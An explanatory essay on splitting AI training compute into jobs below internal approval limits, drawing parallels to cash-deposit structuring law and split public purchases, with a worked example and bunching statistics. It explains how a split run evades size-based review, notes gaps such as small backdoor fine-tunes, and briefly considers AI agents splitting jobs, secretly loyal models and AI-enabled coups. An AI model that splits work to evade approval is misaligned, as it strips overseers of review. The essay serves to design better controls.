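# Splitting compute work into small jobs to stay under internal approval thresholds

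## Approval limits based on job size and why splitting defeats them

Companies that develop AI models train them on large shared pools of computing hardware. A company can require that someone other than the submitter approve any piece of work above a certain size, called the approval threshold. Splitting means dividing one piece of work into parts that each fall below the threshold. People do this for many reasons, most of them mundane. Splitting to avoid a reporting or approval rule is called structuring, a term from banking, where some customers break up cash deposits to stay under the amount a bank must report. Compute structuring is the same practice applied to computing work.

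A size limit on jobs applies to one job at a time, but the company cares about the total computing that goes into a model, and a large model normally takes many jobs.

### Clusters, jobs and checkpoints

A cluster is a set of computers on a fast network that can work on one problem together. For AI work, the most important parts are specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and a big cluster has tens of thousands of them. Many people share a cluster, and a program called a scheduler orders their requests and assigns chips. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, manages this work with Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, according to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024).

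A job is one piece of work submitted to the cluster, with a stated number of chips and a start and end. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so ten chips running for six hours use 60 GPU-hours. Operators count in GPU-hours because they have to ration chip time. The other common unit, the FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Laws on AI set their thresholds in FLOP. A new chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, so a limit written in GPU-hours allows more computation after every hardware upgrade.

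A training run is all the computing that goes into producing one model, whether in one job or many. The model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training repeats one small step an enormous number of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, measure how far the model's output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Each step depends only on the state left by the previous one, which consists of the weights, some bookkeeping that the training method carries along, and the current place in the data. A copy of this state saved to disk is called a checkpoint. Training can resume from a checkpoint the next day, on different chips if necessary.

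Engineers save checkpoints frequently so that a training run can resume after a hardware failure. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a job on 2,000 chips would lose one about every 22 hours, and a single failure can stop the whole job. Operators may also cap how long a job can run so that others can use the cluster, and researchers stop runs to fix a bug or change a setting. A long training run therefore usually appears in a cluster's records as a chain of jobs, each starting from a checkpoint saved by the one before.

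Splitting a job takes no special skill or software. A chain of jobs is also not evidence of wrongdoing, which makes it hard to write a rule against splitting.

### What a size limit is for

The limit exists to stop one person or a small group from training or altering a powerful model without anyone else in the company knowing.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why that might matter. The report, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is about "internal deployment", the use of an AI system solely inside the company that built it. In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They could use it to build a better model, use that one to build another, and end up with abilities that nobody outside the group knows about. The project might start out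 harmless and gradually become harmful. Stix and colleagues point out that it might need very few human intermediaries and leave very little paper trail, unlike ordinary corporate abuse. They also expect that much of the progress could come from better software, in which case outsiders who watch for chip purchases and new data centres would not notice it.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the same worry further. They observe that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A company's leaders depend on engineers in the same way. Once AI systems do the engineering, that check disappears, and a chief executive could direct them to build successors that are secretly loyal to one person. Those successors could pass the loyalty on to later generations, and eventually to systems that governments and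 armies rely on.

Given these arguments, the purpose of an approval rule is fairly modest: to put a second person back into a process that might otherwise have only one. Forethought also recommends that AI developers share information about how they use their computing power, which would bring in still more people, and Stix and colleagues want a dedicated team and an oversight board for internal use.

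Both reports are arguments about future systems, and neither documents an insider at an AI company who has done any of this. The coup report said in April 2025 that the risks it described depended on AI capabilities well beyond what existed then. Even a reader who finds coups far-fetched has reason to want the rule, because an unapproved run of a million GPU-hours costs a lot of money and may produce a model that hasn't been through any of the company's safety tests.

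Even when everyone follows it, a size limit offers little protection in two cases. The first is when the person who wants the secret model also grants approvals. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power, and puts some of its hope in measures, such as government oversight, that no executive can remove alone. The second is when an insider alters an existing model. Training a model a little more on a narrow set of examples can take a minute fraction of the computing that went into it, so an insider who wanted to plant a hidden behaviour might stay under any workable limit with a single small job, without splitting the work. Defending against this requires inspecting the models, their training data and the training code, which Forethought also recommends.

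Approval limits use job size mostly because it is available early and hard to fake. The scheduler has to know how many chips a job needs before starting it, and someone who asks for fewer chips gets fewer chips. A job's name and stated purpose are easier to fake because the submitter can type anything. A size limit also spares most people the approval process, since a typical research cluster runs many small experiments for each large run.

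### An invented example

The company, limit and run below are invented. Every later section uses them.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Approval limit | 50,000 GPU-hours per job |
| One job | 2,000 chips × 24 hours = 48,000 GPU-hours |
| The whole run | 21 such jobs, one a day = 1,008,000 GPU-hours |
| Useful arithmetic per chip | 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second |
| Arithmetic in the whole run | about 1.45 × 10^24 FLOP |
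| The cluster | 100,000 chips = 2,400,000 GPU-hours a day |
| Each job's share of a day's capacity | 2% |

The FLOP figure is 1,008,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The word "useful" is included because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another and never reach their advertised speed.

As a single job, this run would total 1,008,000, about twenty times the 50,000 limit, and would go straight to an approver. Split into 21 daily jobs of 48,000 each, it never reaches an approver, because the scheduler checks each job against the limit separately and the rule doesn't require adding them up. The run also doesn't stand out on the cluster, since it leaves 98% of the capacity free for other people's work on any given day.

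Lowering the limit helps much less than one might hope, because the extra restarts waste little compute. If a run needs C GPU-hours in total and the limit is T, the fewest jobs that stay under the limit is the first whole number above C divided by T. Here that is 1,008,000 / 50,000 = 20.16, so 21 jobs. Halving the limit to 25,000 raises the number to 41. Suppose that each restart leaves all 2,000 chips idle for ten minutes while they load the checkpoint. Each restart then wastes about 333 GPU-hours, so the 20 restarts in the 21-job split waste about 6,700, or 0.7% of the run. Forty restarts would waste 1.3%. An honest team would lose some of this compute anyway, because chip failures also force restarts.

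The lower limit also delays legitimate work, because each job between 25,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours now waits for a signature. Further cuts to the threshold quickly increase the burden on honest researchers while barely hindering someone determined to split jobs. If the threshold falls far enough, approvers receive so many requests that they start approving them with little scrutiny.

Restarts cause a less obvious problem. A team might submit a run as one job of just over a million GPU-hours and get approval, then have a chip fail nine hours in. If the restart needs new approval, the approver will be signing for the same run every day or so and will stop reading the requests. If it doesn't, the company needs a way to tell that the new job continues an approved run. That requires a record of the checkpoints, data and jobs a model came from, known as the model's lineage. The same record gives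 the company much of the information it needs to detect new work falsely presented as a restart.

### Who splits, and why it matters

The rule is meant to catch an insider hiding a run. This person knows the limit, probably knows who reads the logs, and has reason to make the jobs look unrelated. Any control that depends on the submitter's description of the work will work poorly against them.

An AI agent with permission to launch jobs could also split a run into smaller jobs. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo about government agencies and their contractors, argues more generally that a model with authorised access should be treated like any other insider.

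Some teams split jobs only to avoid paperwork. They have a deadline, the approval form takes a week, and they notice that one-day jobs go through without it. They use their own names and an honest project label, and would probably talk openly about the splitting. This is likely to be the most common case, though that is a guess from how people treat forms in general. It still does damage, because the run gets no review and because a harmful split run is easier to hide among many harmless ones. Apollo Research quotes a definition of insider risk from US government policy that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which fits these teams.

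A faster approval form might stop the team from splitting jobs, but it would do nothing about the insider. Adding up jobs by user and project would find the team on the second day, since its members aren't trying to hide, but it might never find someone who spreads the work across users and projects. A company that reports catching many split runs may therefore be catching mostly people avoiding slow paperwork, and may still know very little about its insiders.

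### What OpenAI has published about internal approval

OpenAI has described parts of its own approval system in public, and the parts it describes protect other things than job size.

The 2024 post is mainly about preventing theft of the unreleased model weights on OpenAI's research clusters. An internal service called AccessManager sends each access request to the approvers named in company policy. Access to storage that holds weights requires more than one approver and expires after a set time unless someone renews it. Changes to the code that configures the infrastructure also need several people's approval before they take effect. For jobs themselves, OpenAI uses the Kubernetes admission controller, which can reject a job before it starts. The policies OpenAI describes for the controller cover a job's privileges and network access. A company could also set a size limit there, but the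 post includes no such limit and no rule on who may launch a large job.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) again lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights and detailed logging. It adds internal monitoring for anomalous activity among staff and contractors.

By August 2026 OpenAI had shifted its attention to what models might do during training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it recounts that it paused some of the work on its research clusters after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then cleared the affected workloads one at a time. It also required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on the results) that involves tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. As OpenAI describes it, the rule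 does not depend on job size.

In September, OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It presented this as an early guideline and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. 卜 describes the procedure in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI has since added a way to cut off a research job's model output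 within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

Neither the 2024 post nor the August 2026 post includes a job-size threshold or a case of an employee splitting a run to avoid review. This is weak evidence about what happens inside OpenAI, because the company says it withholds the details of its detection controls and would have little reason to publicize it if it had caught someone splitting runs.

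The September guideline would hold up better against splitting than a size limit does. It applies to both starting and continuing a run, so dividing the run into the example's 21 jobs would not avoid the guideline if the run counted as "frontier". Somebody still has to decide which runs count, and if they decided by job size, splitting would work again. 卜 reports that the procedure also includes a plan to pause all related training when a new flaw undermines the safety case. Nobody can carry out that plan without knowing which jobs are related.

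The August monitoring rule depends on a model's ability rather than a job's size, so splitting a run on a Sol-level model into 21 jobs, or even 2,000, does not avoid monitoring. Each job still loads a Sol-level model. This works for models the company already knows about, but a model trained from scratch in secret has no rating until somebody tests it, and in the example nobody knows the model exists.

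## How banks and courts deal with split cash deposits

Since the early 1970s, banks in the United States have had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. To counter structuring, which means splitting deposits to stay under that threshold, the government requires banks to add up each customer's cash deposits for the day and to report suspicious patterns. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986.

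### The cash report and the one-day sum

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks and some other businesses to keep records and file reports that help investigators. One of these is the currency transaction report, or cash report. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, a bank files one for each deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000 in cash. It has to record who is making the transaction and on whose behalf. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, but they don't need anyone's approval for the transactions.

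*§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Without this aggregation rule, two deposits of $6,000 would escape reporting because the bank would look at each one alone.

The rules block some easy ways round the limit. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank, so splitting cash between them doesn't avoid the limit. Cash received at night, at a weekend or on a holiday counts towards the next business day. The rule covers transactions "on behalf of" a person, so if an owner sends three employees to three counters, the bank must add their deposits together, provided it knows whose money it is. Banks total deposits and withdrawals separately.

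Even banks find some of the aggregation requirements hard to apply. In 2024, *Currency Transaction Reports*, from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the requirements, and FinCEN agreed.

The larger gap is that banks add up a customer's cash deposits only within a single day. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday is under the threshold both times, so the bank doesn't have to file a cash report. The invented training run stays under its approval limit in the same way, with each job at 96% of the limit. The cash equivalent is $9,600 a day for 21 business days, which adds up to $201,600 without any day's total requiring a report.

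### Patterns the daily sum misses

The suspicious activity report is meant for cases like that one. A bank must file it when transactions involve or add up to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a problem, for example that the money comes from crime or that the customer arranged the transactions to avoid a reporting requirement.

FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) answers an institution that asked how hard it must look for structuring when no cash report is due. FinCEN describes two basic forms. In one, a customer makes deposits just under $10,000 on different days. In the other, one or more customers make several transactions, within a day or over a longer period, at one or more branches. FinCEN wants banks to be able to detect both, but it lets each bank set its own monitoring because the right amount depends on the bank's customers,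 products and locations. FinCEN doesn't specify the period over which a bank should add up transactions.

The rule for adding up one day's deposits is public, so anyone can plan around it. Not setting a fixed period for detecting split deposits also makes evasion harder, because a customer who spreads deposits over a month has to guess what the bank's own monitoring will pick up.

| What the customer does | Cash report | Suspicious activity report | Crime of structuring |
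|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows both are for the same person | Yes, if the bank has reason to suspect evasion | Only if the purpose was to avoid the report |
| Deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday | No | Yes, if the bank has reason to suspect evasion | Only if the purpose was to avoid the report |
| Deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No, because each bank adds up only its own transactions | Possible, but each bank sees a single ordinary deposit | Only if the purpose was to avoid the reports |
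| Deposits $9,500 twice a week solely because an insurer limits cash on the premises | No | Possible, until the bank learns the reason | No |

### What the depositor must have had in mind

Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to structure a transaction, or help to structure one, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements (govinfo, *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5324*). The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

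FinCEN's regulations define structuring to cover cash in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, so a depositor can't avoid the definition by choosing smaller amounts or longer intervals. Splitting deposits can be a crime even when the money is lawful, because the crime depends on the depositor's reason for splitting them. In the early 1990s, courts disagreed about how much the government had to prove about that reason.

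The U.S. Supreme Court considered the splitting of cash transactions in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check of any size without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000, each from a different bank.

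Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and had meant to avoid it. The trial judge told the jury that this was enough to convict, and it found Ratzlaf guilty. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause at the time applied to a person "willfully violating" the law, and the majority read this to mean that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal.

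Justice Ginsburg argued in the majority opinion that people don't always split cash for sinister reasons. A small business owner, for example, might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or want to keep an ex-spouse from learning about their money. She also cited an 1862 tax of two cents on bank checks of $20 or more. The Court had found it legal for someone who owed $20 to avoid the tax by writing two $10 checks.

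Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a person who splits cash to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and can hardly complain that he had no warning. He also predicted that prosecution would become difficult or impossible in most cases. The majority doubted this because a jury can infer what people knew from their behavior.

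In September 1994, Congress sided with the dissent by giving section 5324 its own penalty clause, which leaves out the word "willfully". The government now has to prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to avoid the report. It does not have to prove that the person knew structuring was a crime.

### Millions of reports and few convictions

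Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 20.6 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million to 4.8 million over the same years.

FinCEN's review gives no separate total for structuring, but *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an article by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, allows a rough estimate. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.19 million suspicious activity reports in 2025. "Transactions below the CTR threshold" (CTR stands for currency transaction report) made up 8.65% of either the reports or the categories ticked on them; the article doesn't make clear which. Because one report can fall into several categories, the number of reports about such transactions was probably at least 190,000.

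Convictions are much rarer. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from TRAC, a Syracuse University project that tracks federal enforcement, showed four convictions under section 5324 in fiscal 2026, with the year still incomplete. A count for one statute can miss people convicted mainly of another crime, such as drug dealing or tax fraud, and banks' reports help build those cases too. Still, probably very few of the people banks report for small cash transactions go to prison for structuring.

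According to FinCEN's review, IRS criminal investigators opened 11.7% of their cases in fiscal 2025 because of a Bank Secrecy Act report. Of those cases, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report. Because there are many more cash reports, each suspicious activity report was roughly forty times as likely as a cash report to start a case. This is unsurprising, since a bank employee or monitoring system has already flagged the activity as suspicious.

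Cash reports matter more once an investigation is under way. According to the IRS (2026), about two thirds of the investigations opened that year had a main subject with at least one cash report, and in 89% of those, at least one of the subject's reports came from adding up same-day transactions. Adding up the day's transactions therefore provides information about people under investigation. The figures don't show how many of them were trying to avoid a report, because a shop that banks its takings twice a day produces the same kind of record.

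GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement used only a small portion of cash reports. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972, which GAO calculated was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

### The 2017 audit of structuring seizures

The government can also use civil forfeiture to take money involved in structuring, without having to convict anyone. The IRS did this hundreds of times between 2012 and 2014. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) later checked whose money the IRS had taken.

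TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) randomly sampled 306 of 431 investigations in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. The auditors dropped some that did not fit or lacked usable records, which left 278 they could classify. In 252 of these (91%), they found no sign that the money came from crime or was connected with any crime other than structuring and, in some cases, tax offences. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of the 252, and the government kept $17.1 million in the other 231.

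The audit covers people against whom structuring was the main offense the government could show. When investigators can show that money came from drugs, they may well seize it on other grounds, and those cases would not have entered the sample. The audit's figure therefore doesn't mean that 91% of all people who structure cash are otherwise law-abiding.

The case files show that investigators put a lot of weight on patterns. TIGTA had usable files for 235 investigations, of which 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. Both patterns look suspicious, but 29% of the files also listed transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid notice. In 37%, the bank had added up the customer's split same-day transactions and filed a cash report anyway, generally without the customer realising.

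Agents interviewed the owners before the seizure in only 3% of the files. Most interviews took place afterwards. In 141 of 229 interviews, the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted to staying under $10,000 on purpose. In 54 cases, the owner gave what TIGTA considered a reasonable business explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited cash, and in most of these the auditors found no evidence that anyone had checked it. Another 30 owners gave other reasons, including bad advice from a friend or bank employee and not wanting the hassle of the form. In 39 cases, the owner said they wanted to keep the transactions from the government.

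The owners who disliked the form resemble the research teams that split jobs because approval takes a week. Such owners are also easy to catch. TIGTA suggests that some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, which settled cases fast and freed up staff for other work. Agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. A company that judged its monitoring team by how many split runs the team found would create a milder version of the same incentive.

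In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional, and the Justice Department narrowed its own policy the following March. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. The IRS later wrote to about 1,860 owners to explain how to ask for their money back.

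The IRS did not accept that it had broken any rules. Its head of criminal investigation replied that the law makes no distinction between legal and illegal money (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). He was right about the offence itself. In April 2017, members of Congress from both parties reintroduced a bill to impose firmer limits on seizures (Money Laundering News, 2017). The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 imposed such a limit on the IRS.

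### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Banks face a similar temptation to treat a pattern as proof, because they can get into trouble for failing to report. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators tried to discourage this. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) states that a series of transactions near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report. A bank that decides against filing doesn't have to record why. The guidance doesn't change the law, and banks must still have programmes designed to detect structuring. FinCEN said it wanted banks to stop spending resources on work that gives investigators little they need.

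The general threshold was still $10,000 in mid-August 2026, though pressure to raise it was growing. A bill backed by America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade association, would set it at $30,000 and adjust it for inflation. In June 2026 House Republicans wrote to FinCEN asking for higher thresholds and put the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion a year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that the Treasury might act (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). By September the Treasury Secretary was still describing the change as under consideration (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

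The government has lowered the cash reporting threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, such as check cashers and money transmitters, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Lowering the threshold only where the risk seems high avoids burdening everyone else. A company could similarly set a lower approval limit for jobs that use its most capable models.

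### What carries over to a computing cluster

A company can use the same basic arrangement, with a simple sum that runs automatically and a second check for patterns the sum misses. The phrase "on behalf of" is also worth borrowing, so that a job counts towards the project it serves, no matter whose account submitted it. The banking rule's weakness would carry over, because a job can only be counted this way if somebody knows which project it serves.

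Tellers give banks a source of evidence that a cluster seems to lack. In 40% of the files that TIGTA reviewed, investigators used interviews with bank employees to help show what the customer knew. A teller might remember a customer taking back part of the cash after hearing that the bank would have to file a form. The nearest equivalent on a cluster is a user who requests a 60,000 GPU-hour job, sees that it needs approval, cancels it and submits one for 48,000. A company can log that sequence, which is better evidence of intent than a job size close to the limit, but a user who already knows the limit won't produce it.

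Intent matters less to a company than to the government, which has to prove a depositor's intent because it wants to punish that person. A company that only wants a second signature on large runs can ask for one whenever the jobs' total compute is large enough, whatever the reason for splitting them. It has to consider motive only if it also bans splitting and disciplines people for it.

The biggest difference is that a company running its own cluster has a record of every job, however small, while a bank normally sees only the transactions made through it. Ratzlaf went from bank to bank, and each one saw a single purchase below the threshold. US law lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 had registered to do so in fiscal 2025. Yet only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing.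 FinCEN can search across banks, but only through what they report, and an ordinary $9,000 deposit normally produces no report. A company loses some of its advantage over banks if it also rents computing from outside providers and keeps those records somewhere else.

The company also has far less to review. US businesses file about 59,000 cash reports on an average day. The cluster in the invented example has room for at most 50 jobs a day of 48,000 GPU-hours each, so one person could review them all. Much smaller jobs would be harder to review this way, but splitting a run into them would also require many more jobs or take much longer.

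A $9,600 cash deposit on Tuesday doesn't depend on Monday's deposit, so a bank has to guess from names, dates and amounts whether the two belong together. But checkpoints connect the 21 training jobs, so a company that records which job saved each checkpoint and which job loaded it can link them all without knowing who submitted them or why.

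## Split purchases inside organisations and the statistical trace they leave

An approval limit on computing jobs is more like a purchasing rule than a bank's cash-reporting rule. Many organisations let employees make small purchases on their own but require competing quotes or a second signature for larger ones. An employee who finds this slow can place two small orders instead of one large one. The organisation has a record of both orders, just as a company has a record of its computing jobs. Economists have used purchasing records to estimate how often buyers avoid a limit, even when they can't tell which buyers did it.

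### The US federal rule

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most buying by US agencies. Below the micro-purchase threshold, an employee can buy without competing quotes if the price seems reasonable, usually with a government purchase card. Between that and the higher simplified acquisition threshold, an officer buying ordinary commercial goods can request quotes directly from at least three suppliers. The micro-purchase threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000, and the simplified acquisition threshold from $250,000 to $350,000 (Federal Register, 2025). Both increases took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*.

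Federal law forbids officials to divide a purchase above the second limit into several smaller ones (U.S. Code's *Simplified acquisition procedures*). Part 13 of the regulation, on noncommercial goods and services, repeats the ban. Its current text, published in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, forbids officials to divide requirements worth more than the limit in total "merely to permit use of the procedures in this part". Part 12, on commercial goods, has a similar ban for its own thresholds. For micro-purchases, the Defense Acquisition University's guide, *Contracting Cone*, also lists a restriction against splitting requirements.

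A requirement is the agency's whole need, so an office that needs thirty $1,000 laptops has one $30,000 requirement even if it buys them in three orders. A company could likewise apply its compute limit to the whole training run rather than to each job. But neither part of the regulation sets a period over which to add up orders, or a method for deciding which orders serve the same requirement. The word "merely" also leaves room for argument, because an official can usually come up with another reason for placing separate orders.

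Officials with a recurring need can legitimately use a blanket purchase agreement instead of splitting purchases. The agreement names who may place orders and caps the size of each order. It can also cap the total, and the agency must review it at least once a year. A company could likewise approve a long training run once, up to a stated total, and let the team submit as many jobs as it needs.

The FAR Council rewrote these rules in 2025 as model text, which nearly all agencies adopted, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Defense Department switched to the new Part 12 in February 2026 (DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*). In September 2026 the Council proposed formal rules to replace the old text permanently.

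A ban on splitting does not stop officials who can change the approval limit. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a page in a guide for corruption investigators, gives the example of project officials who raise the limit for contracts awarded without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. A company therefore needs to log changes to its approval limit, and exemptions from it, as carefully as it logs compute jobs.

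### How the bunching test works

If buyers keep orders small to stay under a limit, orders pile up just below it and thin out just above. Economists call the pile-up bunching. They measure it in four steps:

1. Sort the orders by size into bins of equal width, and count the orders in each bin.
2. Mark a window around the limit, wide enough to contain the pile-up and the gap.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window, and extend it across the window to estimate what the counts would have been without a limit.
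4. Compare the actual counts inside the window with the curve.

The curve is usually a polynomial, e = β₀ + β₁z + β₂z² + …, where z is the size of the orders in a bin and e is the number expected there. If n is the number actually found, then:

- Excess mass: B = the sum of (n − e) over the bins in the window below the limit.
- Missing mass: M = the sum of (e − n) over the bins in the window above the limit.

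The following invented figures show a year's orders at an organisation that requires a second signature on any order of $15,000 or more. A straight line can serve as the curve.

| Order size | Expected (e) | Actual (n) | Difference (n − e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000–12,999 | 120 | 118 | −2 |
| $13,000–13,999 | 110 | 150 | +40 |
| $14,000–14,999 | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| $15,000–15,999 | 90 | 30 | −60 |
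| $16,000–16,999 | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| $17,000–17,999 | 70 | 71 | +1 |

The window covers the four middle rows. The excess mass is 40 + 90 = 130 orders and the missing mass is 60 + 30 = 90. To compare organisations of different sizes, economists divide the excess by the average number of orders expected in one of the bins below the limit. Here that gives 130 / 105, or about 1.2 bins' worth of extra orders. Chance is very unlikely to produce an excess this large, because with 210 orders expected in the two bins, the count would typically vary by about the square root of 210, or between 14 and 15.

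The test can't identify which of the 340 orders in the two bins are the extra 130. About 210 would have been there anyway, so an order that an auditor picked at random would more likely than not be an ordinary purchase.

The result also depends heavily on the curve used for comparison. Limits and prices both tend to be round numbers, so orders may cluster near a limit for reasons unrelated to it. A change in the limit allows a better comparison. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) studies US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, during which the government raised the simplified acquisition threshold from $100,000 to $150,000. Any cluster below $100,000 caused by round prices should have remained after the change.

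Comparing similar buyers with different limits can also show a limit's effect. In Colombia, an agency's purchasing limits depend on its annual budget, so two agencies with nearly equal budgets can have quite different limits. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, used the agencies with the higher limit to estimate what the others would have done without the lower one. They took the difference between the two groups' contract counts just below the lower limit, and again just above it. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the effect of the limit, even if one group buys more overall.

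### Trimmed purchases and split ones

An agency can get under a limit by splitting a purchase or by lowering its estimated cost, which Ivars and Olave Cruz call shifting. In their example, an agency with a limit of $7,112 needs something it expects to cost $7,250. It can place two contracts of $4,000 each, or it can put the estimate at $6,900. Of the two methods, only splitting is illegal in Colombia.

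Shifting moves a purchase from just above the limit to just below it without changing the number of purchases, so the excess below the limit matches the gap above it. Splitting creates extra orders and can also remove purchases from far above the limit, where the loss is spread thinly and hard to see. In the worked example, 90 shifted purchases would explain the whole gap and 90 of the 130 excess orders. The other 40 could come from 20 purchases of about $28,000, each split in two.

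This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because some buyers respond to a limit by abandoning the purchase. Carril estimated that raising the US threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million. Abandoned purchases widen the gap without adding to the excess, so they can hide splitting in the totals. Some versions of the test, designed for income-tax data, adjust the curve until the excess and the gap match. That is reasonable for taxpayers, because one taxpayer can't become two, but it would erase the difference that reveals split purchases.

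Ivars and Olave Cruz studied about 120,000 contracts that Colombia's national agencies made from 2018 to March 2024. Colombian law required an auction for all of them, with a more complicated format above each of two limits. They found a spike at both limits. The lower one came mainly from shifting, while splitting seemed to be the main cause of the upper one. They also searched for split purchases directly by matching contracts from the same agency with similar types, dates, values and durations. Carril, too, concluded that the spike in US contracts reflected real changes in what agencies bought rather than splitting.

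A spike below a limit is therefore evidence that people respond to the limit, but not that they are splitting purchases. In Colombia, the spike at the lower limit was almost twice as large in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, which suggests that officials may have stayed under the limit because they were hurrying to spend their budgets before the year ended.

### Whether avoiding the limit does harm

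Economists disagree about what happens when officials avoid the stricter procedure. Comparing contracts above and below a limit won't settle the question, because officials choose which side to be on. Those who stay below it may be the most corrupt, or they may just be the busiest.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, examined a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms could compete for contracts below new limits. Contracts bunched just below the limits, mostly in construction and services, less so in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was a firm with anonymous owners rose threefold. Anonymous ownership doesn't prove corruption, but it would help an official who wanted to steer money to a friend.

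Hungary made a similar change, letting officials use a procedure with more discretion below a certain contract value. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, used the reform and a model of how officials choose a procedure to separate the effect of discretion from the effect of who uses it. Discretion raised prices, led to less productive contractors and benefited firms with political connections. Atlatszo's *Below the radar*, an investigation by Hungarian journalists, put suppliers' revenue from contracts just below a limit at almost 6 billion forints (around €20 million) since 2011. The investigation did not estimate what this revenue would have been without the limit, so the figure includes contracts that would have been that size anyway.

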